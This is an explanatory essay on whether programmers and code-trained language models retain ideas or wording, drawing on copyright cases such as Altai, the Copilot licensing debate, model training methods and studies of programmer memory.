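# Do programmers and language models learn different things from code?

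## What counts as an idea in a program, and what does a language model receive?

Large language models are computer programs that learn to continue text by processing very large amounts of it. The models that help people write software learn largely from code that programmers have published, and many of those programmers object. One of their arguments is that a programmer who studies someone else's code learns its ideas, which anyone may reuse, while a model learns statistics about the wording. Whether this is true depends on what people remember and what models retain. It also depends on what "idea" and "wording" mean in a program, which US lawyers have argued about for fifty years, and on what a model receives during training, which is easier to state exactly.

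A small function will serve for both. Suppose a program holds a sorted list with no repeats and needs the position of one item. Binary search looks at the middle item, discards the half that cannot contain the target, and repeats on the half that remains. A list of a million items takes at most twenty looks. In the Python language:

```python
def find(items, target):
    low = 0
    high = len(items) - 1
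    while low <= high:
        mid = (low + high) // 2
        if items[mid] == target:
            return mid
        if items[mid] < target:
            low = mid + 1
        else:
            high = mid - 1
    return -1
```

The function returns −1 when the item is not in the list.

### Idea, expression and merger

American copyright law treats programs as literary works, but it protects only their expression, the particular way they are written and arranged. Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act (17 U.S.C. 102(b)) withholds protection from "any idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery". A US Copyright Office circular, *Ideas, Methods, or Systems*, also lists formulas and algorithms as unprotected. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *17.4 Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression*, copyright covers the expression of an idea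 but never the idea itself. Nobody can therefore own the halving method through copyright, and a programmer who learns it from the function above may write another binary search and sell it.

The Supreme Court applied this rule to a bookkeeping system in *Baker v. Selden* (1880). Charles Selden had published a book that explained the system and included ruled forms for using it, and a competitor named Baker then published forms with a very similar layout. The Court held that Selden's copyright covered his explanation but not the system. The copyright didn't cover the forms either, because nobody could use the system without them.

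Some ideas can be written in only a few ways. For example, a programmer can calculate a midpoint with `mid = (low + high) // 2`, where the double slash divides and rounds down, or with `mid = low + (high - low) // 2`, but there are not many other sensible choices. If copyright protected each of these, the owners would in effect own the calculation of a midpoint. Courts avoid this through the doctrine of merger, which leaves both the idea and its wording unprotected when there is only one way to write the idea, or very few.

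Merger applies more broadly to software than to novels because programmers want efficient code. In *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc.*, Judge Walker (1992) reasoned that a task may have many possible solutions but only one or two efficient enough to be worth using. Walker added that programmers working independently will often settle on the same efficient design, so a match between two such designs is weak evidence of copying.

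### How a court separates them: *Computer Associates v. Altai*

*Altai* also established the best-known American test for copying the structure of a program, and the case involved both kinds of borrowing. Computer Associates sold a program that scheduled jobs on IBM mainframes. One component, ADAPTER, translated the scheduler's requests for whichever operating system the customer ran. In January 1984, Claude Arney, a programmer who had worked on ADAPTER, left for a rival, Altai, and took the source code with him, knowing that this breached his employment agreements. He persuaded Altai's James Williams that the company's own scheduler needed a similar component, without saying where the suggestion came from, and built one in a few months. Altai called it OSCAR, and about 30% of its code came from ADAPTER.

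Computer Associates found out in 1988 and sued. Williams, who by the court's account had not known about the copying, asked Arney which sections came from ADAPTER, locked the stolen code away and excluded Arney from the project. Eight programmers who had never worked on OSCAR then spent about six months rewriting those sections from a description of the services the component had to provide. Altai accepted liability for the original version and paid $364,444. The appeal concerned the rewrite, OSCAR 3.5, which contained almost none of ADAPTER's text but, according to Computer Associates, still had its structure.

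To decide such a claim, Walker set out three steps.

The court begins with *abstraction*, describing the allegedly copied program at rising levels of generality, from the lines of code up to the overall purpose. The trial judge had used five levels: object code (the numerical instructions the machine runs), source code, parameter lists (the information that passes in and out of each subroutine), the services the program needs from the operating system, and the general outline. For `find`, the bottom level is the twelve lines as written. The next level up is the method of keeping two bounds, testing the middle, and moving one bound. The top level is only the purpose, to locate an item.

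The next step is *filtration*, in which the court removes at each level whatever copyright does not protect. This includes ideas, wording or structure that efficiency dictates (merger again), material already in the public domain, and anything that outside circumstances impose, such as the hardware, compatibility with other programs or ordinary industry practice. Very little of `find` would survive. The halving is an idea, the midpoint line merges with it, and returning −1 for a missing item is a common convention.

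In the last step, *comparison*, the court asks whether the defendant copied any of what remains and how much the copied part matters to the plaintiff's program as a whole.

The trial judge found no infringement in OSCAR 3.5 at any level. Almost no lines of code matched. A few parameter lists and macros (single instructions that set off a longer sequence) resembled protected parts of ADAPTER, but they were too few to matter. The other similar lists and macros were in the public domain or followed from what the program had to do. The overlap in operating-system services followed from the operating system itself. The organisation charts were alike, but the judge gave that no weight because the design was obvious to anyone who knew what such programs did. The appeal court agreed, and the copyright claim over the rewrite failed.

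OSCAR 3.5 still used Arney's central idea, a separate component to deal with the operating system. Copyright law allowed Altai to keep it, but trade-secret law might not have. In an amended opinion, the court sent the trade-secret claims back for trial because a rewrite free of protected expression could still contain secrets that Arney had brought from a former employer. Because Arney had worked with the source files at hand, the case shows how a court sorts what a programmer took, but not how much a programmer remembers.

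### Four kinds of similar code

Software engineers call two similar pieces of code clones, whether or not anyone copied them, and most experiments on code models borrow this vocabulary. *A Survey on Software Clone Detection Research* (Roy and Cordy, 2007) mentions "accidental cloning", where programmers write similar code because they are using the same libraries for similar jobs. The survey sorts clones into four types, which *A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking* (2020) defines by what the two fragments still share.

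A Type-1 clone of `find` differs only in comments, spacing and layout. A Type-2 clone may also differ in names and literal values. If someone replaces `low`, `high` and `mid` throughout with `left`, `right` and `centre`, the midpoint line becomes `centre = (left + right) // 2` and the function behaves as before. Renaming is the simplest meaning-preserving change, an edit that alters a program's text but not what it does.

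In a Type-3 clone someone has added, removed or modified whole statements, as in this restructured version, which waits until the search has finished before checking for a match:

```python
def find(items, target):
    low = 0
    high = len(items)
    while low < high:
        mid = (low + high) // 2
        if items[mid] < target:
            low = mid + 1
        else:
            high = mid
    if low < len(items) and items[low] == target:
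        return low
    return -1
```

A Type-4 clone does the same job with dissimilar code. The plainest example drops binary search altogether and reads the list from the start:

```python
def find(items, target):
    for position, item in enumerate(items):
        if item == target:
            return position
    return -1
```

On a sorted list without repeats it gives the same answers, but it may need a million looks where binary search needs twenty.

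Types 1 and 2 have firm definitions, but Types 3 and 4 do not. *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (2025) points out that there is no agreed limit on how similar the text of a Type-4 pair can be before it counts as Type-3. Suppose a programmer writes binary search as a function that calls itself on half the list. This version uses the same method as the original but shares little of its text, so it probably belongs in Type 4 with the front-to-back scan, which uses a different method. A copyright lawyer would treat the two cases differently, because one programmer has reused an algorithm and the other has only solved the same problem. Clone types classify programs by similarity of text and behaviour, so they do not show where one idea ends and another begins.

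### The disputed line

Courts have not agreed on what counts as an idea in a program either. In *Whelan v. Jaslow* (1986), a case about software for dental laboratories, a federal appeals court held that a program's purpose is its idea and that everything not necessary to that purpose is expression. Read literally, that rule would make the halving method expression, because a front-to-back scan serves the same purpose. The court in *Altai* rejected the rule, reasoning that a program contains many ideas, at least one for every subroutine. Another appeals court then rejected *Altai*'s test in *Lotus v. Borland* (1995). The Supreme Court has not settled the matter. It divided equally over *Lotus*, and in *Google v. Oracle* (2021) it assumed for the sake of argument that the code at issue was copyrightable and decided the case on other grounds.

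Duan (2026), in *What Is Copyrightable in Software?*, traces the trouble with software copyright to three propositions that cannot all be true: copyright protects code, copyright does not protect methods of operation, and code is a method of operating a computer. According to Duan, some judges have avoided the contradiction by treating the exclusion of methods as partly repealed for software, or by protecting any working part whose author had a creative choice. Others have held that a program contains some protectable expression without saying what it is, as Duan says of *Altai*, or have made protection so thin that only literal copying infringes.

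Duan responds by arguing that code is more than a method of operation. A part of a program belongs to its operation if changing it would change the output, the order of instructions or the contents of memory. Much of a program doesn't meet this test and exists for human readers: comments, most spacing, the names of variables used only inside one subroutine, the choice between equivalent ways of writing a step, and often the order in which subroutines appear. Duan considers these parts to be the expression that copyright protects. In `find`, they include the names `low`, `high` and `mid`, although Duan allows that very common names may go unprotected and that no single element is likely to be enough for protection. The name `find` is part of the operation because other programs use it to call the function.

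Much of what Duan would protect is the layout, comments and names that clone researchers set aside in Types 1 and 2. Someone could therefore remove a good part of the protectable matter by renaming every internal variable and reformatting the file, while keeping everything that makes the program work. This is awkward because Judge Learned Hand warned in 1930, in a passage that *Altai* repeats, that a plagiarist must not escape by "immaterial variations", and Duan's theory would make some of those variations material.

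One of Duan's examples comes from a lawsuit against GitHub, whose Copilot tool writes code with a language model. The plaintiffs compare a Copilot function called `isEven` with a solution from a JavaScript textbook and call the two the same apart from line breaks, which make no difference to the program. Duan replies that line breaks are part of how code communicates meaning to a reader, so the two versions differ in expression. Their most striking similarity is an odd method, subtracting two repeatedly until zero or one remains, which is part of the code's operation. They also share some expression, such as the variable name `n` and the absence of braces. Showing that a model has reproduced a piece of code therefore doesn't establish how much of the match is expression.

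### What training gives a model

Nobody labels any of this for a language model. When OpenAI built an early coding model, Codex, it collected 179 gigabytes of Python files from 54 million public repositories. Training software turns such files into sequences of tokens, short pieces of text that the model reads and predicts as units. As *TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) explains, the usual method starts with single characters or bytes and merges those that often occur together in a large body of text, regardless of the programming language's grammar. A compiler always divides `x+1` into three parts, with or without spaces. In an example from *TokDrift*, a model's tokenizer splits `.factorial` into `.factor` and `ial`, but adding a space after the dot produces `.` and ` factorial`, although the program means the same. Such mismatches between tokens and grammar are common. *Are you going to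 finish that?* (2026) examined samples in six programming languages and found that at least half of punctuation marks ended in the middle of a longer token, for every tokenizer tested except Gemma's, where the figure was about 17%.

The basic training task is next-token prediction. At each point in a file the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and training penalises it according to the probability it gave the token that actually follows. The penalty for a whole text, the loss, is

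L = −Σ log p(token | preceding tokens)

with one term in the sum for each token. A token to which the model gave probability 1 costs nothing, and the cost climbs steeply as the probability nears zero. Here is the start of the midpoint line, with a plausible division into tokens, invented probabilities and natural logarithms:

| Token | Probability | −log p |
|---|---|---|
| `mid` | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| ` =` | 0.98 | 0.02 |
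| ` (` | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| `low` | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| ` +` | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| ` high` | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Total | | 1.41 |

Suppose the model gives `centre` in the renamed copy a probability of only 0.02, since few programmers use that name here, and predicts the remaining tokens as well as before. The name alone then contributes 3.91 to the loss, and the total rises to 4.63, although both lines compute the same midpoint. The loss counts wording whether or not it affects what the code computes, and has no separate term for the idea.

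The loss doesn't show whether a model has learned more than wording. A model might give `low` a probability of 0.90, and so have a loss of 0.11, because this exact line occurred thousands of times in its training files. It might also do so because something in its internal activity represents that `low` and `high` hold the two ends of the search, so a midpoint has to involve both.

The probabilities come from the model's weights, adjustable numbers of which a large model has billions. After each batch of text, training software calculates how a slight change in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

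new weight = old weight − step size × (change in loss per unit change in the weight)

This procedure is gradient descent, and developers repeat it over enormous quantities of text. Whatever the model keeps of `find` is in small changes to weights that it also uses to process every other text, not in a stored copy of the function.

Developers now train coding models by reinforcement learning as well as text prediction. The model writes its own attempts, a scoring program grades them, and gradient descent makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simple score for code: an attempt gets 1 if it passes a set of tests, and 0 if it fails or takes longer than three seconds. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes training a recent coding model with rewards from tests, and also having it work through tasks over many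 steps. Other developers reward a model for working out what code does. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026), the model receives a program and an input, reasons about what the program will print, and scores +1 for the right output and −1 for a wrong one.

Rewards of this kind do not depend on how the code is worded. Every version of `find` above would score 1 on tests that use sorted lists without repeats, unless a list were long enough for the front-to-back scan to run out of time. Some developers add a reward for resemblance to a reference solution, because a bare pass or fail gives a model little to learn from. A survey, *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), recommends similarity only as a supplement where tests are available, since running the code is the more faithful measure. But reinforcement learning starts from weights that next-token prediction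 has already shaped, and a function that the model repeats word for word from a training file gets the same test score as one it has worked out afresh.

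## How does the argument for a difference run, and who makes it?

People who argue that programmers and models learn different things from code usually do so in a few sentences of a blog post or comment thread, and leave some steps out. In full, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A programmer who reads code keeps its ideas and later writes new expression.
2. Ideas are free for anyone to reuse.
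3. People are free to learn from code because ideas are all they take from it.
4. A model receives only sequences of tokens, and its developers train it to predict the next one.
5. A model therefore keeps patterns of expression instead of ideas.
6. So the freedom that people have to learn from code does not carry over to models.

According to this argument, a programmer who reads the binary search function `find` and needs something similar a year later will remember to keep halving the list and write a new function around that method, whereas a model trained on `find` will only become slightly more likely to put `high` after `low +`.

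The argument's claims about what programmers remember, how developers train models and what models retain are empirical, while its claims about freedom are normative. Copyright law settles that ideas are free, but the argument also depends on the claim that people may learn from code because they take only ideas. A rival reason is that reading isn't copying. In *Fair Learning*, the legal scholars Lemley and Casey (2020) point out that copyright gives owners control over copying, distributing and publicly performing a work, but not over reading it. If this is why people are free to learn, a programmer with a perfect memory has the same freedom as a forgetful one, and it matters less what either of them keeps.

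The claim that a model keeps only patterns of expression is an inference from how it is trained, and the inference fails if predicting text can lead a model to represent what the text means. The argument's account of training also fits the Copilot of 2021 better than current coding models, which developers reward for passing tests as well. In a discussion of Copilot on the technology site OSnews, one reader expected developers to train models on standardised forms of code, so that incidental names and formatting would matter less.

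### The free-software movement and Copilot

GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, announced Copilot in June 2021. Its chief executive, Nat Friedman, said that training on public data was fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission, and that the output belonged to the user. Much of the opposition came from the free-software movement, whose licences let anyone study, change and share a program. Many of these licences are copyleft, meaning that anyone who distributes a work based on the program must release it on the same terms. The movement therefore wanted to know whether a model, or the code it writes, is a work based on its training data. A lawyer can answer that question without any view of how programmers learn, and the movement's early documents mostly answer it that way.

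The Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL, the best-known copyleft licence, asked for papers on the subject that July and offered $500 for each one it published. Robertson (2021) explained in *FSF-funded call for white papers on philosophical and legal questions around Copilot* that the Foundation had already condemned Copilot because it required proprietary software and ran as a service instead of as a program under the user's control. The call listed further questions, none of which concerned how people learn. One was whether training was fair use. Another was whether a trained model is a compiled version of its training data or something more like source code, which users can modify through further training. Compiling a program doesn't remove its copyright, so if a model really were a compiled version, it would hardly matter what it had learned.

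Two of the papers that the Foundation published in February 2022 took opposite sides. One of them, *If Software is My Copilot, Who Programmed My Software?*, is by Bradley Kuhn, a policy fellow at the Software Freedom Conservancy, a group that defends copyleft. Kuhn says that the trained model is probably a "work based on" its inputs, but that only a court can settle the matter. Kuhn gives little reasoning for this view, which is partly deliberate, since the essay advises activists to keep their counter-arguments to themselves until there is a case to fight.

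Most of Kuhn's argument is about the burden of proof. Fair use is a defence, so Microsoft and GitHub must show that it applies. The nearest precedent, *Authors Guild v. Google*, allowed Google to scan books so that people could search them, whereas Copilot writes new code. Kuhn also asked the companies why, if training raised no licensing problem, Microsoft had not trained Copilot on the code of its own Office programs, and they had no immediate answer. In the essay, Kuhn doesn't discuss how programmers learn or object to machines learning from code as such. Kuhn imagines an acceptable future in which anyone may copy and retrain the models and all the code the models write is copyleft.

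In *Copyright Implications of the Use of Code Repositories*, law professor John Rothchild and Daniel Rothchild, then a doctoral student in computer science, conclude that Copilot probably does not infringe. They reason that a programmer writes code to do a job such as sorting a list, while GitHub uses it for a different purpose, to teach a system to write code. They expect a court following *Altai* to find that Copilot's output copies only ideas when it isn't verbatim. They say the same of a developer who reads a suggestion for inspiration and then writes something else.

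They rely on GitHub's statement that about 0.1% of suggestions contained verbatim snippets from the training data. They warn that this figure excludes near-verbatim copies, such as a snippet with only the variable names changed, and that these copies weaken the case for fair use. They don't compare human and machine learning either. Their view of the output is hard to reconcile with the claim that a model keeps only expression, but it is a prediction about how a court would compare two pieces of code, so it is weak evidence of what the model retained.

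### Programmers who state the argument

The clearest statement by a programmer comes from Drew DeVault, who blogs as sircmpwn and founded a competitor to GitHub, a conflict of interest that the posts disclose. In *Is GitHub a derivative work of GPL'd software?* (2021), written days after GitHub announced Copilot, DeVault declined to say whether a model is a derivative work (roughly, a new work based on an existing one). But if it is, DeVault pointed out, GitHub's own software might now derive from copyleft code, because nearly 300 GitHub employees had used Copilot in an internal trial, and GitHub might have to publish that software.

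A year later, DeVault argued for a difference in *GitHub Copilot and open source laundering* (2022). DeVault agrees that if a programmer studies free software and applies "those lessons, but not the code itself" to original projects, the result is not a derivative work. But DeVault denies that machine learning works this way, calling it "a glorified pattern recognition and reproduction engine". Most of the argument for a difference is that models take the code itself, while people take lessons they can use without creating a derivative work.

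DeVault's evidence is a single example from another programmer, Armin Ronacher, who had shown Copilot reproducing a famous function from the video game *Quake III Arena* word for word, with the wrong licence attached. The function is a fast way to calculate an inverse square root. DeVault acknowledges that the prompt was deliberately suggestive and that a model may be capable of some originality. The example proves that a model can retain the wording of a well-known function, but it can't show that the model retains nothing else, which the contrast with people requires.

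The same post has a second argument that doesn't depend on what the model learned. DeVault reasons that a model must be a derivative work of its training code because it results from applying an algorithm to that code. But a table of word frequencies also results from applying an algorithm to a set of books, and it would be odd to call the table a derivative work of every book.

A shorter version of the argument appeared in the comments on LWN, a news site for Linux and free-software developers. One reader had suggested that Copilot was only exercising the freedom to study how a program works, which free-software licences grant to everyone. anselm (2023), in a comment on *Rebecca Giblin on chokepoint capitalism*, replied that Copilot doesn't study how programs work, only "what bits of syntax appear next to one another and how frequently". This fairly describes the training task, but anselm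 offers it as a description of everything the model learns. The dispute has continued since the original Copilot. In 2026 LWN noted that Claude had surely trained on earlier versions of chardet, a Python library at the centre of a quarrel over AI rewriting.

Outside programming, opponents of the comparison with human learning often rely on differences other than what people and models learn. The Copyright Alliance's *Comparing AI Training to Human Learning Is Cartoonishly Absurd*, from a group that represents copyright owners, stresses that AI companies make complete copies of huge numbers of works and sell products that compete with them. It also quotes the novelist David Baldacci, who read everything by John Irving but cannot, "unlike AI", remember every line. Except for the point about memory, these objections would stand even if models learned only ideas or programmers remembered a good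 deal of wording, so evidence about what each side retains can't do much to confirm or refute them.

### Replies from copyright scholars

Lemley and Casey argue that people and machines both copy a work's expression to get at something other than the expression itself. In one of their examples, the game publisher Accolade wanted its games to run on Sega's Genesis console, so it copied Sega's code to work out how games communicated with the machine. A federal appeals court held in *Sega v. Accolade* (1992) that the copying was fair use because it was necessary to get at functional parts of the code that copyright doesn't protect.

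Lemley and Casey think most machine learning is similar. A person can take the ideas from a book by reading it, but a developer can't train a system on those ideas without copying the whole book into a data set. They propose that courts presume a developer's purpose is fair when the developer wants only the unprotected parts of a work, a principle they call "fair learning". They think people and machines should each be free to learn "in the way they naturally learn".

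Lemley and Casey accept that some cases are harder, such as MuseNet, a neural network that composes music in the style of particular artists. Its developers want the expression itself, and its music may compete with the originals. A code generator is similar in that its output can replace the programs it trained on. But users mostly want those programs for what they do, and Lemley and Casey suggest extending their principle to people who copy software for its function.

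Fair learning depends on the developer's purpose in training the model, while DeVault's argument depends on the result. A developer might be interested only in the algorithms in the code and still produce a model that can recite whole files. DeVault would count the recitation as proof that the model had not learned as people do. But the recitation wouldn't necessarily change the purpose of the training, so the training could still qualify as fair learning, even though the recited files could infringe.

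Matthew Sag, another legal scholar, coined the term "non-expressive use" for copying that isn't meant to let anyone enjoy or understand the original expression. Brauneis (2024) sets out Sag's case at length in *Copyright and the Training of Human Authors and Generative Machines* in order to criticise it. Sag's example is an image model trained on many pictures of coffee cups. The model stores relationships between pixels that are more common in pictures with cups than in pictures without them. When asked for a cup, it draws a round white one with a small handle, and the result doesn't closely resemble any particular training picture. Sag concludes that training is a non-expressive use as long as the outputs are not substantially similar to the expression in any particular training work.

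For code, the equivalent would be a model that has processed thousands of binary searches and kept what they have in common. That would include the halving method and probably also the names `low`, `high` and `mid`, which are common but don't affect how the search works. So what many programs share is sometimes a habit of expression rather than an idea, although copyright may not protect anything so common.

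Sag and anselm could agree that a model keeps statistics about the works it trained on. For anselm, this shows that the model hasn't studied how programs work. Sag concludes that the model has taken nothing that copyright protects, because statistics drawn from many works are not any author's expression.

Some programmers defend training on code by comparing models directly with people. farnz (2022), in a comment on *Class action against GitHub Copilot*, argued that neither reading code nor the resulting brain state infringes, even if that brain state contains literal copies of the code. farnz said that only repeating memorised code can infringe, and expected the same principles to apply to Copilot. On this view, people are free to learn from code even if they remember its wording as well as its ideas, and the argument doesn't deny that models keep wording too.

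On OSnews, one reader called it hypocritical to judge AI by a different standard from human developers, who also learn from copyrighted textbooks and code. Another answered that people mostly stay within the law because they forget the finer details of what they read. Neither gave evidence about how much programmers forget.

### Three meanings of "expression"

According to Brauneis, Sag and others who call training a non-expressive use slide between three meanings of "expression":

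- *Constitutive expression* is the individual choices an author makes, apart from facts, theories and functional elements. In `find`, the halving method is functional and so doesn't count. The choice of a name for the midpoint could count, at least on the theory of software copyright that Duan proposes.
- *Actionable expression* is a group of such choices that is complex enough for copyright to protect, so that another work containing it would infringe. One variable name is far too little, but the names, comments and layout of a long file might be enough.
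- *Felt expression* is the pleasure or other aesthetic reaction that a work produces in someone who experiences it. A programmer may admire a neat function. As far as anyone knows, a computer has no such reaction.

Brauneis finds all three meanings of "expression" in Sag's work. Sag uses the constitutive meaning when he separates expression from facts and functional elements, the actionable meaning when he asks whether outputs are substantially similar to training works, and the felt meaning when he asks whether anyone enjoys the copied work.

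The word "idea" is just as ambiguous. In *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930), a film had borrowed several elements of a play, including a romance between a Jewish and an Irish Catholic character who hide it from their families. Judge Learned Hand classed these elements as ideas. They were the playwright's own creative choices, but there were too few of them to protect. Similarly, a programmer who "keeps the ideas" of a program might be keeping an algorithm, or small choices of expression such as a way of naming variables or wording comments. Copyright protects neither, but only the algorithm fits the claim that people learn ideas while models learn expression.

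Brauneis argues that people and machines both learn from constitutive expression. AI companies have told courts that their models learn only facts and the basic structure of language. Brauneis replies that developers want models to work in many styles and choose their training data accordingly. The captions that Stability AI used to train its image generator, Stable Diffusion, include the names of artistic movements and thousands of artists. The pictures of cups include an Impressionist painting and a surrealist sketch of a castle in a teacup, so a model trained on them learns more than what a cup looks like.

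Brauneis writes that readers seldom remember the exact words of a book. They remember techniques, styles, moods and broad outlines, and they remember a pattern better after meeting it in many works. Brauneis concludes that what a model preserves is fairly close to what a human author learns. He cites no memory experiments, and he makes an exception for music, because people often do remember a melody note for note.

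How far this applies to programs is unclear, because much more of their text is functional. Brauneis gives an example based on the book in *Baker v. Selden*. A tool that read Selden's explanation of his bookkeeping system and produced only a spreadsheet that carries out the system would have used the book to learn an unprotected method. A text generator trained on the same book also gets better at writing explanations, so it uses Selden's expression. A coding model that learned only the halving method from `find` would resemble the spreadsheet tool, and one that also learned habits of naming and commenting would resemble the text generator. Coding models write names and comments as well as working instructions, so they presumably learn both methods and habits of expression, but Brauneis does not measure the proportions.

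Brauneis does not conclude from this that AI companies may train on whatever they like. People have no general right to copy works to learn from them. Someone who photocopies a whole library novel to study its style infringes copyright, even if nothing from the novel appears in their own writing. Brauneis separately argues that training exceeds human limits on which copyright law relies, and the Copyright Alliance cites him as an ally for this argument.

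The original argument works only if models keep expression and people do not, in the same sense of "expression". If the word means individual choices, models do keep expression, but on Brauneis's account so do people. Felt expression does separate people from computers, but mostly defenders of training rely on that difference. They reason that if nobody experiences a work during training, nobody has used its expression. The remaining sense is actionable expression, which Brauneis says neither people nor models usually copy. He treats verbatim copying by models as an engineering problem that developers can largely fix, while DeVault treats one instance of it as a sign of how models work in general. Choosing between these views would require knowing how often, and at what length, programmers and models each reproduce code they have seen.

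## What do programmers remember of code they have read?

Research on prose provides good evidence that people remember ideas but forget wording. An experiment published in 1967 had 96 people listen to 24 recorded passages and, after each one, decide whether a test sentence they heard was identical to one in the passage. Some test sentences changed the meaning of the original, and others changed only its form, for example from active to passive. When the test came straight after the original sentence, people noticed both kinds of change. After another 80 to 160 syllables of the passage, which is less than a minute of speech, they still noticed changes of meaning but did little better than chance on changes of form.

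The psychologists Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna distinguish verbatim memory, which is memory for exact wording, from gist memory, which is memory for meaning. In their theory, people form both at the same time, but verbatim memory usually fades sooner. If that holds for code, someone who reads the binary search function `find` will soon forget the names and layout but remember that it repeatedly halves the search range.

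What is true of memory for prose may not hold for code, because exact wording matters more in a program. Listeners can follow a story without noticing whether a sentence was active or passive. But changing `low <= high` to `low < high` in the binary search function `find` makes it miss some items that are in the list. Programmers therefore have to attend to a program's exact text, at least briefly, to understand it.

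### Experts recall more of the exact text

Shneiderman (1976), in *Exploratory Experiments in Programmer Behavior*, gave 79 people two short listings in the language FORTRAN. One was a working program that compared 40 numbers with a threshold, then printed a count and a total for the numbers above it and for the rest. The other consisted of the lines of a different program in random order. People had three minutes to memorise each listing and four minutes to write it down. A line counted only if it was identical to the original and in roughly the right place, so anyone who wrote `10` for `10.0` lost the line. These are the average numbers of correct lines:

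| Experience | People | Working program (20 lines) | Shuffled program (17 lines) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None with FORTRAN | 42 | 7.1 | 4.1 |
| End of a first FORTRAN course | 10 | 10.2 | 4.6 |
| Taking more advanced courses | 18 | 12.7 | 5.4 |
| Graduate students and faculty | 9 | 17.3 | 6.4 |

Shneiderman explains this result by chunking, in which people group several items into a unit that they can remember as one. The working program began with four lines that set four variables to zero, and an experienced reader could take them in as a single step. Someone new to FORTRAN had to learn most of the program line by line, or even symbol by symbol. If the experienced programmers simply had better memories, they should have done well on the shuffled listing too, but there was little in it that anyone could group.

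The two listings differed in content and length, so Shneiderman ran a second experiment with normal and shuffled versions of one 74-line program. Experienced graduate students who saw the normal version wrote down 24.8 lines on average, and those who saw the shuffled version wrote 18.9. Shneiderman had hoped for a bigger gap, and suspected that people had raised their scores by writing out repetitive lines such as `CONTINUE`. Even those who saw the normal version recalled only about a third of it after 15 minutes of study, although they had just five minutes to write, which may have lowered their scores.

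McKeithen, Reitman and colleagues (1981), in *Knowledge Organization and Skill Differences in Computer Programmers*, found a similar pattern with a 31-line program in another language, ALGOL W. They gave each of 53 participants, only six of them experts, either a normal or a scrambled version. Participants studied it for two minutes and wrote down what they could remember, repeating this for five rounds. Experts recalled more of the normal version than beginners did, but had no reliable advantage on the scrambled one. By the last round, all three experts who had seen the normal version could reproduce the line `FOR I := 1 UNTIL TRIALS + 1 DO`, which opens a loop for reading in a table of numbers. So could 83% of the intermediate group, but none of the beginners.

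The experts' lead on the normal version grew from round to round, whereas experts' lead had shrunk in similar studies of chess and the board game Go. Programmers often return to the same files for months, so they may remember those files much better than a single reading would suggest.

In a second experiment, McKeithen and colleagues studied how people form chunks. Twenty-two people learned 21 of ALGOL W's reserved words, such as `IF` and `WHILE`, from cards and then recited them 25 times. The researchers treated words as a chunk if a person always recalled them together. One beginner had apparently grouped the words by spelling, and another had strung them into phrases such as "true is real then false". The experts grouped the words by their use in programming, and their groupings were very similar.

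These results are a problem for the simplest form of the premise, because the people who understand a program best also remember the most of its wording, at least for a few minutes.

### Remembering a line or rebuilding it

A programmer who reproduces a line of code exactly may not have memorized it. In *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge*, Soloway and Ehrlich proposed that experts know many programming plans, which are stock fragments of code for common jobs. One example is the running total, which sets a variable to zero and then adds each item to it in a loop. Plans can contain other plans. For example, a plan for computing an average includes one for counting. Soloway and Ehrlich proposed that experts also know "rules of programming discourse", the conventions for combining plans.

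*Stimulus Structures and Mental Representations In Expert Comprehension of Computer Programs* (Pennington, 1986) describes how plans could explain the recall experiments. An expert may remember only which plans a program uses and expand each one into code when asked for the text. For example, an expert who remembers "running total" could reproduce the line that sets the total to zero, without remembering the line itself, because running totals start that way.

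Soloway and Ehrlich's own experiments give some support to this account. When they removed a line from a program and asked programmers to fill it in, the programmers tended to write the line the plan called for. Programmers also had more trouble understanding programs that disrupted the usual plans.

In experiments where people studied a program and then reconstructed it, experienced programmers often wrote versions that did the same thing with different syntax. We would expect this if people rebuild code from plans. Neither Shneiderman nor McKeithen's team gave credit for a line that did the right job in other words, so their scores don't measure how many ideas people remembered after forgetting the exact text.

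Rebuilding a program from its method doesn't easily explain how programmers recalled the names, though. The main variables in Shneiderman's working program were `XSMALL`, `NSMALL`, `XLARGE` and `NLARGE`, and at least one of them appears in nine of the 20 lines. Someone who remembered only the method could have written `count` or `sumAbove` instead, and would have scored at most 11. The most experienced group averaged more than 17, so they must have remembered names as well as plans. The names follow a pattern, with `X` for a total and `N` for a count. Noticing it probably left programmers with much less to memorise than four separate names, but they still had to remember some of the wording.

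### Steps first, purpose later

Pennington's results suggested that programmers organise what they remember of code by the order of its steps. Pennington had expected them to organise it by purpose and the flow of data, as the theory of plans predicts. In the first of two studies, 80 professional programmers with about ten years' experience on average studied eight 15-line extracts from working programs, for four and a half minutes each. Half the programmers read FORTRAN and half read COBOL, a language for business programs. Pennington told them to concentrate on understanding the code and not to memorise it.

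The professionals answered yes-or-no questions about different aspects of each extract. One question about a program that processed customers' orders was whether a total started at zero, which is a detail of a single operation. Another was whether the program would compute an average, which concerns its purpose. The professionals got 15% of the questions about single operations wrong, 21% of those about the order of steps, 28% of those about how one value affects another, and 34% of those about purpose. Guessing would have produced about 50% errors, so the 34% error rate means that many of the professionals had a poor grasp of what a 15-line extract was for.

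Pennington also tested how programmers organised their memories of the code. People recognise an item faster just after seeing another that is close to it in memory. If memory follows plans, seeing the line that sets a total to zero should speed up recognition of the line that adds to the total, even when other code separates them. If memory follows the order of steps, seeing a line should do more to speed up recognition of other lines in the same sequence or loop. Lines from the same sequence or loop did speed up recognition more, by 105 milliseconds on average and by 237 milliseconds among the quarter of programmers who had understood the extracts best.

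The professionals recognised about 92% of lines correctly, but this is weak evidence that they remembered exact wording. Each false line paired a variable from the extract with an operation that hadn't involved it. Pennington deliberately left out paraphrases and misspellings, so people could reject a false line by remembering what the program did with each variable. To repeat the prose experiment with code, a researcher would have to include changes that preserve meaning. They could show people `find`, for instance, and later ask whether they had seen the version with `left` and `right` in place of `low` and `high`.

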